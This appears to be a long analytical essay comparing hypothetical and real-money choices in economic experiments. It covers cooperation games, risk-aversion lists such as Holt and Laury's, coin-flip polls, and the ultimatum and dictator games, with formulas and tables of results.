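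Fewer people cooperated in the 50p version, both in the first round and over all ten, although the differences in individual choices are small enough to be chance. This counts against the idea that fear of loss held people back, because cooperators in that version had only half as much to lose. One explanation is that players also had less reason to rescue each other, because the people they might rescue would get 50p anyway.

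Konovalov and colleagues propose a change to the model that could account for both falls:

$$V_i = (1-\lambda)\,\pi_i + \lambda\, g\left(\sum_{j \neq i} h(\pi_j)\right)$$

The function h turns each other player's money into a value, and g turns the sum of those values into an overall level of concern. Suppose, for example, that h is the square root and g leaves the sum as it is. Doubling the prize then doubles what you could lose yourself, but multiplies the value of rescuing the others by only 1.41. If you expect 70% of players to cooperate, the weight you must put on others relative to yourself rises from 0.13 to 0.18. In the 50p version it rises to 0.22, because your own possible loss halves but the value of a rescue falls by about 70%. (The paper's own condition for the 50p version leaves out the halving of the player's loss, which makes a fall in cooperation look easier to explain than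 it is.)

If real people were like this, the sceptics would have a good argument about life and death. Multiplying the stakes by 100 would make your own loss 100 times as important but the others' losses only ten times as important. The required weight would rise from 0.13 to 1.3, which means caring more about strangers than about yourself, and hardly anyone does. But Konovalov and colleagues built the new model to fit these results, and the evidence that concern for others grows more slowly than concern for oneself comes from the two £2 groups. The square-root example also implies a larger fall in the 50p version than in the £2 version, which is the opposite of what happened. Other choices of g and h might fit better, but we would need new data to show that any of them is right.

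Even the players who failed also lost nothing they already owned. Konovalov and colleagues deliberately avoided taking money away from players, citing a 2005 study by Ondrej Rydval and Andreas Ortmann in which the threat of losses made people cooperate more. If the same held in the button game, making players risk their own savings might increase cooperation, at least for small sums. But by Taleb's standard, nobody in the experiment had skin in the game. Experimenters have also raised stakes much further than a pound or two in bargaining games.

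### Accounts at risk on Glosso

In April 2026 Aella, who has a following on X, ran the button game with users' accounts at stake. According to Pirate Wires, she randomly selected 10% of the users of Glosso, her small social media site, and had them choose red or blue. If fewer than half chose blue, permanent bans would follow. She "ended up with the same results" as the polls, according to the article.

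In some ways this is a better test than the experiment with shapes. The users faced a real loss, voted on the same colours as in Urban's poll, and couldn't make up for a bad result in later rounds. Someone who has spent months on a site and has friends there might mind losing an account much more than losing a pound.

Pirate Wires doesn't say how many people voted or what percentage chose blue. It says that "those accounts" would be banned, but it's also unclear whether that means the accounts that chose blue or all the accounts in the selected 10%. If a blue defeat meant banning all of them, red offered no protection, and even someone who cared only about their own account had reason to choose blue. Choosing blue would then not be evidence of willingness to take a risk for others.

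Even if only blue voters were in danger, a small number of votes would make the result imprecise. If 100 people voted and 58% chose blue, for example, the true share among Glosso's users could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 67%. Users of a small site run by someone they follow may also be friendlier to one another than strangers are, and some may have doubted that she would ban up to a tenth of them. They had probably seen the earlier polls too, which would have given them reason to expect blue to win. At most, the trial suggests that a modest but real threat didn't cause an immediate rush to red.

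### A cooperation game in 125 countries

A much larger experiment gives a better idea of how willing people are to cooperate with strangers and what they expect from each other. *Homo cooperans* (2026), published in *Science* by the economists Armin Falk, Teodora Boneva, Peter Andre and Felix Chopra, covers 101,123 people in 125 countries. They took part through the Gallup World Poll, an international survey whose interviewers contact randomly chosen people by phone or in person.

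The researchers paired each participant with a stranger from the same country. In the US version, each person could take $100 or $70, and if both chose $70, the researchers would also donate $400 to fight global warming. In other countries, the sums were in local currency, adjusted for prices. The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026) reports that 69% of participants overall cooperated by taking the smaller amount. On average, though, participants expected only 47% of people in their country to do so.

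The game is about strangers and trust, but it differs from the button game in ways that affect what the 69% can show.

| | Button game for money | *Homo cooperans* |
|---|---|---|
| People who decide together | 7 | 2 |
| Cost of cooperating if it succeeds | Nothing | 30 dollars |
| Cost of cooperating if it fails | £1 in the basic version | 30 dollars |
| Who benefits | Other cooperators in the group | A climate charity |

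In the button game, people who are confident that others will cooperate can expect to lose almost nothing by joining them. In the climate game, cooperating costs 30 dollars whatever the other person does, so confidence affects only whether players expect the money to achieve anything. Players also can't rescue a partner who has cooperated, because the partner ends up with 70 dollars either way. So unlike the button game, which measures willingness to take a risk for people who have taken the same risk, the climate game measures willingness to make a small sacrifice for a shared cause.

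However, cooperating takes a similar amount of goodwill. If you think your partner will cooperate with probability b, cooperating costs you 30 dollars and brings the charity 400b dollars on average. At the expected rate of 47%, that is 188 dollars, so cooperating is worthwhile for anyone who values a dollar given to the charity at 16 cents or more. At the actual rate of 69%, the threshold would be 11 cents. Both thresholds are close to the 13p in the seven-player game, so it isn't surprising that a majority cooperated in both games.

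Participants' choices were unlikely to affect what they were paid, although the researchers call the experiment incentivised. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), which analyses half of the same sample, describes the payment scheme. In 114 of the 125 countries, interviewers told participants that the researchers would draw one country at random and pay 10% of its participants according to their choices. Each person's choice therefore had about a 1 in 1,140 chance of counting, and giving up 30 dollars reduced their expected payment by less than three cents. In the other eleven countries, legal or practical obstacles ruled out payment, so the choice was hypothetical.

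Andre and colleagues tried to encourage people to take the question seriously anyway by telling them: "If you are randomly selected, this is a real decision." But an interviewer was listening, and someone who wanted to look generous could do so for a few cents. The data could be used to check whether people were less cooperative in the countries that offered payment, because *Replication instructions for Homo cooperans* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2026) lists the hypothetical answers as separate variables. This would be a weak test, because countries where payment was impossible may differ from the others in many ways that affect cooperation. Randomly assigning people in the same country to the paid or hypothetical version would have been far more informative.

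Some people also didn't take part in the game, which was voluntary. The raw data cover 129,902 people, and the published analysis omits 22% of them. People who dislike helping strangers may have been more likely to decline. The team adjusted its samples for characteristics such as age, education and income, but this can't correct for differences in goodwill between people who are otherwise alike.

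There is some evidence that people's answers reflect what they do outside the game. Cooperation ranged from 28% in Egypt to more than 90% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and Andre and colleagues compared these national rates with records of real behaviour. A country whose cooperation rate was one standard deviation higher had about ten more blood donations per 1,000 people, and eight percentage points more of its population had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. But richer countries were also more cooperative, and they tend to have better blood services and easier access to vaccines, so these simple comparisons exaggerate how much the game predicts. They also don't show whether people who cooperate in the game are more likely to give blood than others in the same country.

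National rates in the climate game were positively related to those in a 42-country study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They were unrelated to national scores that another team calculated by pooling more than 1,500 cooperation studies. Andre and colleagues attribute the lack of a relationship to the mixture of methods in the pooled studies, which is plausible, since many of them differed in their rules and most used students.

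Overall, 69% of people cooperated, but people expected 47% to. This gap appeared in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86% cooperated but people expected about 48% to. The team concludes that people are too pessimistic about one another. That is true within the survey, where people were asked how many of 100 other respondents would choose the smaller amount. But if many people chose it because doing so cost them almost nothing, the guesses might be closer than the 69% to how people behave when they really have to give up the money. People with no idea what to guess may also have said "about half", which would pull the average towards 50%.

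People who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves, though this link was much weaker in Egypt than in Finland. They may partly have been assuming that others were like them. To test whether expectations can change behaviour, the researchers told a randomly selected group that most of the world's population considers climate change a serious problem. People in that group expected more cooperation from others and cooperated more themselves. The message could have made the cause seem more important as well as increasing trust, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of expectations.

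Pessimism about others would discourage cooperation more in a button vote than in the climate game. In the seven-player experiment, people who expected the others to cooperate with probability 47% would have needed to value a stranger's pound at 43p for cooperation to be worthwhile, more than three times as much as people who expected 70%. In the climate game, the same drop in expectations raises the requirement only from 11 to 16 cents.

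## Gambles for imaginary and real money

Choices in a gamble with known odds don't depend on what people expect of one another, as choices in the button game and the climate game partly do. In July 2026, one such gamble spread on social media: would you rather have $50,000 now, or flip a coin for a 50% chance of $1 million? YouGov (2026) asked Americans this question on 27 July, five days after asking Britons the same question in pounds. According to the news site Straight Arrow's *The viral '$50k or coin-flip for $1M' question is less about math*, 15,887 Americans and 4,598 Britons answered. Most in both countries chose the cash, though Americans were slightly more willing to flip.

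The coin flip pays $500,000 on average, ten times the sure amount, so the majority showed risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. In *Internet nonsense and the St. Petersburg paradox*, the blogger skullsinthestars (2026) describes online commenters who called people innumerate for turning down an even better gamble, a 50% chance of $50 million.

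### Who should flip the coin?

The paradox in the blog post's title is an old reason not to judge a gamble by its average payoff. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and a prize that starts at $2 doubles with every tails. The average payoff is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay a large sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli's answer in 1738 was that an extra dollar matters less to people the more money they have. Economists often express this with the formula

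$$u(w) = \frac{w^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

where w is a person's wealth, u is how much that wealth is worth to them, and r is their relative risk aversion. Someone whose r is 0 cares only about the average payoff. When r is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of w, and every doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. A higher r means more caution.

A person should be indifferent between the cash and the coin when

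$$u(w + 50{,}000) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(w + 1{,}000{,}000)$$

With logarithmic utility this reduces to (w + 50,000)² = w(w + 1,000,000), so w is about $2,800. Anyone with more wealth than that should flip. More risk-averse people need much more wealth before flipping makes sense.

| Relative risk aversion | Flip for $1 million if your wealth is above | Flip for $50 million if your wealth is above |
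|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,800 | $50 |
| 2 | $55,600 | $50,100 |
| 3 | $123,000 | $121,000 |

Making the prize 50 times larger hardly changes the answer for the two more cautious people. When r is 2, utility is −1/w, which rises towards zero as wealth grows without reaching it. For someone who has $50,000, gaining another $50,000 for certain covers half of that distance, and a coin flip can't cover more than half on average, however large the prize. So a person with modest savings can turn down a 50% chance of $50 million without miscalculating.

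It is harder to decide what to count as wealth. A 25-year-old with no savings may expect to earn a million dollars over the coming decades. If she counts those earnings, she needs a relative risk aversion of about 15 to prefer the cash, far more than economists usually find. If she has debts to pay this year and can't borrow against her future salary, it makes more sense to leave the earnings out. Straight Arrow quotes a Reddit user who preferred $100,000 to a coin flip for a million because the money would pay off loans and cover a fiancé's schooling.

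Uri Gneezy, one of the economists behind the Nairobi experiment, told Straight Arrow that no economic model clearly explains the poll, but that regret theory comes closest. According to that theory, people take the cash because they expect that if they lost the coin flip, they would be reminded of it every time they paid a bill. The calculation above can explain why people with little money take the cash, without any appeal to regret, but regret might be needed to explain why people with secure incomes also take it.

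At least one person says he has made a choice like this for real. Straight Arrow reports that a man named Togi told a podcast he had bet a $1.9 million home on a coin flip and lost. If he had won, he would have kept the home and gained $2 million. Someone with logarithmic utility should accept that bet only if they have more than $36 million in other wealth.

### Holt and Laury's ten choices

A single choice between cash and a coin flip shows only whether someone's risk aversion is above or below one level. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) introduced a list of ten choices that measures it more precisely. Each row offers a safer gamble, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of getting the higher prize is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last.

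| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average from the safer gamble | Average from the riskier gamble | Risk aversion (r) at which they are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
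| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | None |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks the safer gamble four times and then switches. Someone who picks it six times has an r between 0.41 and 0.68. These values are calculated by applying the formula to the prize alone, ignoring whatever else the person owns, so they aren't comparable with the values for the coin flip above.

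If people's r stayed the same at all stakes, multiplying every prize by 20 would multiply the utility of both gambles by the same number, and nobody would change a choice. To test this, Holt and Laury had 175 people at three American universities go through the list several times. About half were undergraduates, a third were MBA students and the rest taught at business schools. Everyone first chose for the prizes in the table, with one row drawn at random for payment. Then some imagined prizes 20 times larger, some played for those prizes in cash, and about half did both, imagining the prizes first. To play for the large cash prizes, people had to give up their earlier winnings, so that these wouldn't affect their choices, and nobody declined. Finally, everyone chose for the small prizes again.

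Holt and Laury then ran sessions with another 37 people, using prizes 50 or 90 times the original. At 90 times the original, the safer gamble paid $180 or $144, and the riskier one paid $346.50 or $9.

| Size of the large prizes | People | Safe choices, small real prizes | Safe choices, large imaginary prizes | Safe choices, large real prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
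| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

The people who faced both kinds of large prize were no more cautious with large imaginary prizes than they had been when playing for a couple of dollars, but when the money was real, they became more cautious with each increase in the prizes. A third of the people who played for the largest real prizes took the safer gamble in all of the first nine rows, avoiding any chance of ending up with $9.

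Because the same people made both sets of choices, the experiment also tests whether imaginary answers identify cautious individuals. At 20 times the original prizes, 42 of the 93 people made exactly as many safe choices for real money as for imaginary money. Another 44 made more safe choices for real money, so they had underestimated their own caution, and 7 made fewer. Holt and Laury concluded that people facing imaginary stakes can't imagine how they would behave under large real ones, contrary to Kahneman and Tversky's assumption. This conclusion fits the average result but is too strong for the 42 people who made the same number of safe choices both times.

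The imaginary answers also did not reveal a change in who was cautious. At the small stakes, men made on average about half a safe choice fewer than women, but this difference disappeared at the high stakes. A researcher who could afford only the small prizes would have reported a sex difference that may not exist when more money is involved.

To describe how caution grew, Holt and Laury fitted a more flexible formula to the real choices:

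$$U(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-a x^{1-r}}}{a}$$

Here x is the prize, r is 0.269 and a is 0.029. Relative risk aversion now varies with the prize. It equals r + a(1 − r)x^(1−r), which is 0.30 for a prize of $2, 0.58 for $40 and 1.21 for $180. The formula fits the data closely, but its predictions are badly wrong for much larger sums. U cannot exceed 1/a, and a sure $77 is worth half of that, so a person who followed the formula would take $77 over a coin flip for a billion dollars. This makes the formula unsuitable for predicting what people would do with YouGov's question.

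The YouGov result also suggests a limit to the finding about imaginary money. If we ignore existing wealth, as Holt and Laury do, anyone whose r is above 0.77 prefers $50,000 to the coin flip. That corresponds roughly to seven or more safe choices on the list. Only about 15% of people were that cautious when they imagined prizes of up to $77, compared with 39% when the same prizes were real. Yet most of YouGov's respondents took the imaginary $50,000. They may have been drawn to a guaranteed sum, which the list doesn't offer until its last row. Or people may ignore the difference between an imaginary $4 and an imaginary $77 but still notice that $50,000 would change their lives. The Nairobi students, for example, became more cautious when imaginary sums grew a hundredfold.

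### Did the order of the choices matter?

Holt and Laury's participants always played for small prizes before large ones. Choosing for $2 first may have changed how they reacted to $40. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested this with 178 people at the University of South Carolina, all playing for real money. One group of 123 went through the list at the original prizes and then at ten times those prizes, while the other 55 saw only the larger prizes.

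Estimated relative risk aversion was 0.37 for the small prizes. For the large prizes it was 0.74 among people who had seen the small ones first, but 0.57 among people who hadn't. So about 0.20 of the apparent 0.37 increase came from the size of the prizes and 0.17 from seeing the small ones first. Harrison and colleagues still agreed that larger real prizes make people more cautious.

Their experiment had no imaginary prizes, so it did not test whether order could also explain the gap between imaginary and real money. In the original sessions, people who faced both kinds of prizes had always made choices about large imaginary prizes before playing for large real ones. Holt and Laury responded in 2005 with new data from the University of Virginia, where 168 students each went through the list only once, under one of four conditions.

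| | Original prizes | 20 times larger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real money | 5.7 safe choices | 6.7 safe choices | +1.0 |
| Imaginary money | 5.6 safe choices | 5.7 safe choices | +0.1 |

The pattern held. Another 48 students played for small real prizes and then large ones, and their average number of safe choices rose from 6.1 to 7.1, the same increase of one. Order seems to have affected how cautious people were in South Carolina, but it can't explain the difference between the real and imaginary groups in Virginia, because nobody in those groups had been through the list before.

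### Experiments in which payment made little difference

Other experiments have found that people choose between gambles in much the same way whether the money is real or imaginary. The most thorough took place online in April and May 2020, with 821 clients of a large German bank, 244 professional investors and 415 students at the University of Innsbruck. Each person took four standard tests of risk-taking. The first was Holt and Laury's list. In the second, people chose repeatedly between a coin-flip gamble and a sure amount. In the third, they picked one of six coin-flip gambles. In the fourth, they decided how much of €24 to invest in a project that would either return two and a half times the investment or lose it all. The sums for students were a quarter as large.

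The researchers randomly assigned people to receive either a fixed fee alone or a fixed fee plus their winnings from one decision, drawn from one of the four tests. That gave 12 comparisons between paid and unpaid choices, four for each kind of participant, and ten of them showed no significant difference. Both exceptions were on Holt and Laury's list, where paid students and paid professionals were more cautious than unpaid ones by 0.27 of a standard deviation, or a little under half a row. Paying people for their choices didn't make them think longer or choose more consistently.

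Six months later, 213 of the students came back and did the tests under the opposite condition. Their average choices again didn't differ significantly between real and imaginary money, and individual students tended to make the same or similar choices both times. This is better evidence than most that unpaid answers can predict which people will take more risks with real money, at least in gambles for a few euros.

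Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues (2021), in *To pay or not to pay*, shortened Holt and Laury's list to five rows and tried it in three countries. At the University of Seville, they randomly assigned 179 students to groups in which everyone, one in ten or nobody was paid. The prizes were €5 or €4 for the safer gamble and €10 or 10 cents for the riskier one. Students chose the safer gamble an average of 2.85 times when everyone was paid, 2.77 times when nobody was, and 2.33 times when one in ten was. Paying students at random may have led them to take more risk, but the difference could be due to chance.

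The team's interviewers then took the short list to the homes of parents of young children in rural northern Nigeria and in and around Copán, Honduras. In both places, parents made similar choices whether the team paid everyone, one in ten or nobody. Results from other field studies are mixed. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite experiments in Rwanda and Canada in which real and hypothetical choices matched, and one in Senegal in which women reported more willingness to take risks when the question was hypothetical.

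*Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation* (Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman, 2024) reports three experiments with over 3,800 participants in total. In the first, people named a price for a card that the researchers would buy back for a stated sum. The researchers then drew a random price, and anyone who had asked for that price or less sold the card at the random price. The best strategy is to ask for exactly what the card is worth, so any other answer is a mistake. People made the same mistakes whether their payment was certain, a matter of chance or imaginary. This suggests that payment doesn't help people understand a confusing task, but it is limited evidence about gambles, because the card had a known value and the task therefore didn't measure risk preferences.

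The third experiment did involve gambles, and the payment scheme affected some choices. People chose more safely if they were paid for every decision and neither option was certain. Drichoutis and colleagues suspect that Holt and Laury found an effect of payment because their list is unusually demanding. The 2020 experiment partly supports this, since the list was the only one of its four tests in which payment mattered. But the Nairobi students faced a single simple choice and still responded to larger sums about twice as strongly when the money was real.

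### Were the payments large enough?

In Holt and Laury's Virginia experiment, paid and unpaid students made almost the same choices when the top prize was $3.85. Another experiment with prizes that small can therefore confirm this result, but it can't contradict their claim about large stakes.

One way to compare stakes is to use the fifth row of the list, where each prize has a 50% chance. The safer gamble in that row has a slightly lower average payoff, but choosing it affects earnings only if the researchers draw that row for payment.

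| Experiment | Largest prize | Chance that the row counts | Average cost of choosing safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt and Laury, original prizes | $3.85 | 1 in 10 | 2 cents |
| Holt and Laury, 20 times | $77 | 1 in 10 | 35 cents |
| Holt and Laury, 90 times | $346.50 | 1 in 10 | $1.58 |
| 2020 experiment, students | €11.55 | 1 in 40 | 1 cent |
| 2020 experiment, investors | €46.20 | 1 in 40 | 5 cents |

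The students in the 2020 experiment had about as much financial incentive as Holt and Laury's participants did at the smallest stakes. The investors had more, but their top prize was about 1% of the average household income that the bank's clients reported, roughly €4,300 a month. The researchers deliberately chose small and moderate sums because most experiments use them, and they say their results may not hold for larger ones. The top prize in Seville was about two and a half times Holt and Laury's smallest top prize.

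These experiments can still help researchers decide whether to spend their budget on small payments for gambles, and they suggest that the money would usually be better spent on more participants. But they don't show whether someone who imagines a coin flip for $1 million behaves like someone who is about to flip the coin. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well*, which compares random-payment schemes using Holt and Laury's list, cites extensive evidence that people become more cautious as the real prizes grow.

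### Equal averages and equal effects

Even when paid and unpaid people are equally cautious on average, a change may affect them differently, as in Fitzgerald's food-label example. Here is an invented version for gambles, in which half of the participants see small prizes and half see large ones:

| | Small prizes | Large prizes | Average | Effect of larger prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real money | 5.0 safe choices | 7.0 safe choices | 6.0 | +2.0 |
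| Imaginary money | 5.9 safe choices | 6.1 safe choices | 6.0 | +0.2 |

Larger prizes had only a tenth of the effect on choices when the money was imaginary that they had when it was real. The difference between the two effects is 1.8 safe choices, and measuring it requires an experiment that varies both the size of the prizes and whether they are real.

Most of the experiments that found no difference between paid and unpaid choices didn't test whether some other change would affect both equally. In the 2020 experiment, for example, German bank clients were about as cautious with imaginary money as with small amounts of real money, but the experiment didn't test whether a warning about losses or a doubling of the prizes would have the same effect on both groups.

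Holt and Laury's Virginia experiment did vary both the size of the prizes and whether they were real, but they tested the effect of size separately for real and imaginary prizes. They found a significant change in people's choices only for real prizes. This doesn't establish that the two effects differ, because the result for real prizes might have narrowly passed the threshold for significance and the other narrowly missed it. Holt and Laury needed to test the difference between the effects, which was 0.9 safe choices (1.0 for real prizes minus 0.1 for imaginary ones). If the students' answers varied about as much as those of the people in the 2002 experiment, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.0 either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from roughly zero to almost two.

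The Virginia data alone would leave some doubt. The 2002 data make the case much stronger, because 44 people became more cautious when the prizes changed from imaginary to real, and only 7 became less cautious.

A non-significant difference may mean that two groups are alike or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. In Seville, paid students made 0.08 more safe choices on average than unpaid ones, but with about 60 students in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 fewer to 0.5 more. An effect as large as the one payment had on Innsbruck students is well within that range. To show that two conditions are equivalent, researchers need to decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that every plausible value is smaller. The 2020 experiment comes much closer to this for the bank's clients, because there were enough of them to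 reduce the margin of error to about 0.14 of a standard deviation, or a quarter of a row on the list. For small stakes and people like these clients, it is reasonable to conclude that paid and unpaid choices are nearly the same on average.

### Larger stakes in villages and on television

Some researchers have raised the stakes by running experiments in places where money buys more. The best-known early example is Hans Binswanger's experiment in rural India, published in 1980. He offered people in 240 farming households a choice of gambles whose largest real prizes exceeded a month's income for an unskilled labourer. Holt and Laury report that most of the farmers were considerably risk averse, and that they tended to become more so as the prizes grew.

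Binswanger had also measured risk aversion by interview, asking the villagers which sure amounts they would accept in place of risky prospects. Their answers were completely inconsistent with the choices people made for money, and they varied with the interviewer. The mismatch was worse than any in Holt and Laury's data, where hypothetical choices were close to real ones for small sums. But the interviews and gambles also differed in format, so we can't attribute the whole discrepancy to the lack of payment.

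Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata took a similar approach in China in 1992 and found that people sought less risk as the prizes rose. Their participants seemed fond of risk at first, probably because the researchers asked what price they would sell a gamble for, and people tend to ask a lot for something they already own. Vernon Smith and James Walker multiplied the prizes in laboratory auctions by as much as 20 and found only an insignificant increase in cautious bidding. The effect of stakes evidently depends on the task, but where real stakes have changed choices, they have mostly made people more careful.

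The stakes are even higher on the television game show "Deal or No Deal", whose Dutch version had a top prize of €5 million. A contestant picks one of a set of closed briefcases, each with a prize inside, and then opens the others in stages to find out which prizes are gone. After each stage, a "banker" offers a sure amount for the contestant's own briefcase. In 2008, Thierry Post, Martijn van den Assem, Guido Baltussen and Richard Thaler published a study of 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States.

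Their caution depended heavily on what had already happened in the game. Contestants who had just eliminated the largest prizes became more willing to gamble, as though the banker's offer were a loss they had to win back. Contestants who had been unusually lucky also took more risks. Students playing a classroom version for much smaller real prizes reacted to good and bad luck in the same way. Post and his colleagues concluded that people judge sums of money mainly against what they have come to expect, and much less by absolute size.

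This complicates Holt and Laury's result, since it suggests that $40 feels like a large prize partly because people have recently been choosing between prizes of $2. It would also explain the order effect in South Carolina. All the contestants on the show were playing for real money, so it doesn't test hypothetical answers, and people who volunteer to gamble in front of an audience may be bolder than most. Still, their choices show that a person's caution can change within half an hour of play, which makes it hard to predict just by imagining the gamble.

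People who answer the coin-flip question disagree about what they should compare the money with. In *Bobby Bones Show Debates* (2026), The Bobby Bones Show's summary of an American radio discussion, a listener from Louisville argued that someone who loses the flip is back where they started. The host replied that once the offer is made you already have $50,000, and flipping means giving it up. People answering a poll can take either view, but someone with a cheque in front of them would probably find the host's more natural. This is a second reason, besides the size of the stakes, to expect an even larger majority to take the cash if the offer were real.

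## The ultimatum and dictator games

The gambles in Holt and Laury's list affect only the person choosing. People's answers to many other hypothetical questions, including the button puzzle, also depend on how they feel about strangers. Economists study those feelings with the ultimatum and dictator games, which people can play for money or answer as poll questions.

In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982, two strangers divide a sum, say £10. One of them, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. They get the suggested shares if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder rejects. If both wanted only money, the responder would accept a penny, and the proposer, knowing this, would offer one. But in industrialised countries proposers offer 40% to 50% on average, according to *Stake size effects in Ultimatum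 Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019), and responders tend to see offers below 20% or 30% as unfair and often reject them.

In the dictator game, one person decides how much to give and the recipient can't refuse. Dictators have no selfish reason to give anything, but in a 2011 review, Christoph Engel found that they gave an average of 28% of the money and only about a third gave nothing.

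Economists pay participants so that their choices have consequences, but even then people don't always choose whatever earns them most. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects £2 out of £10 gives up £2 to stop a stranger from getting £8. So when people say in a poll that they would refuse an unfair offer, we can't dismiss the answer just because refusing would cost them money.

### What should a selfish proposer offer?

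If a proposer offers a share x of the money, and responders reject offers of that size with probability r(x), the proposer keeps an average share of

$$(1-x)\,(1-r(x))$$

*Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games* (Slonim and Roth, 1998) reports rejection rates from an experiment in Slovakia. In the version with the lowest stakes, 24 proposers made ten offers each, each to a different stranger. The sum to be split was 60 crowns, about two and a half hours' wages.

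| Share offered | Number of offers | Rejected | Average share the proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or more | 84 | 1% | 49% (for an offer of exactly half) |
| About 47% | 52 | 10% | 48% |
| About 42% | 59 | 24% | 44% |
| About 37% | 27 | 41% | 37% |
| About 30% | 18 | 56% | 31% |

A proposer who cared only about money should have offered half, or very slightly less. So an equal split in this game may come from either generosity or fear of rejection. One proposer in the experiment offered almost nothing ten times in a row, and only one responder accepted.

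Comparing proposers with dictators helps to separate fairness from fear of rejection, since a dictator's offer can't be rejected. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both games with real money and found that the results differed significantly. They concluded that fairness alone can't explain what proposers do.

### Paid and unpaid players

Forsythe and colleagues also ran both games without payment. The paid games gave much the same results when repeated, and doubling the money made no difference, but the results of the unpaid ultimatum game changed when it was repeated. This makes a single unpaid group an unreliable basis for predicting behaviour, even if unpaid players match paid ones on average.

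Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, ran a larger comparison on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They randomly assigned 756 people to one of four games, with or without the chance to win up to a dollar, so each condition had about 95 people. Unpaid dictators gave away 43.8% and paid dictators 33.2%, which fits the self-flattery explanation for hypothetical bias.

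Ultimatum proposers did not follow the same pattern. They offered 46.1% when unpaid and 49.7% when paid, a difference of borderline significance in the opposite direction. Responders said in advance which offers they would accept, and payment had no significant effect on the lowest offer they would take. But more of the unpaid responders gave answers that made little sense, such as accepting a low offer while rejecting a higher one. Payment seems to have made responders more careful without making them more or less demanding. (With only a dollar to divide, though, a paid responder who rejected an offer of 30% gave up 30 cents, so the paid version was nearly free as well.)

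In *Hypothetical and Real Incentives in the Ultimatum Game and Andreoni's Public Goods Game*, Gillis and Hettler (2007) had economics students in Pennsylvania play ten rounds of the ultimatum game with $10 at stake. First-round offers averaged $3.98 with real money and $3.68 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over all ten rounds, the averages were $4.00 and $3.29, a significant difference. Gillis and Hettler suggest that unpaid proposers worried less about rejection because they had no money to lose. Responders accepted 78% of paid offers and about 60% of unpaid ones, but once Gillis and Hettler adjusted for the size of the offers, payment had no significant effect on acceptance.

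I would be cautious about the result for proposers, as there was only one paid session, with 12 proposers.

The three unpaid sessions averaged $2.96, $3.05 and $4.09, so the paid session's average fell within their range. Because the unpaid sessions differed by more than a dollar, a single paid session is weak evidence about the effect of payment.

A poll probably overstates how much dictators give, but it may slightly understate how much proposers offer, because a larger offer also helps protect the proposer's own share from rejection.

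### Rejecting larger sums

One per cent of $10 is 10 cents, while one per cent of $10 million is $100,000. The economist Lester Telser used a similar comparison to argue that people should reject fewer unfair offers as the stakes grow, because each rejection means giving up more money. Responders who judged offers purely as percentages would reject a given percentage just as often at any stake.

Slonim and Roth tested this by running their experiment with 60, 300 and 1,500 crowns. The largest sum was worth about 62 hours' wages.

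| Share offered | Rejected, 60 crowns | Rejected, 300 crowns | Rejected, 1,500 crowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 49.5% | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 40% to 44.5% | 23.7% | 12.5% | 4.9% |
| 35% to 39.5% | 40.7% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Under 35% | 56% | 37% | 37% |

Responders became much more willing to accept moderately unfair offers as the stakes rose. The last row understates the change, because the offers under 35% were generally lower at the highest stakes. Of those 46 offers, 20 were below 25%, compared with one of 18 at the lowest stakes.

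A selfish proposer with 1,500 crowns should therefore offer less than half. An offer of about 42% would leave the proposer with 55% on average, and one of about 37% would leave 63%, though that figure comes from only 13 offers. Proposers seem to have learned some of this, since their first offers didn't differ significantly between stakes but their offers tended to fall over the ten rounds when the stakes were higher. Going much lower was still a mistake, because responders rejected nine of the 16 offers between 20% and 24.5%. Three responders turned down 40% of the largest sum, each giving up about 25 hours' wages.

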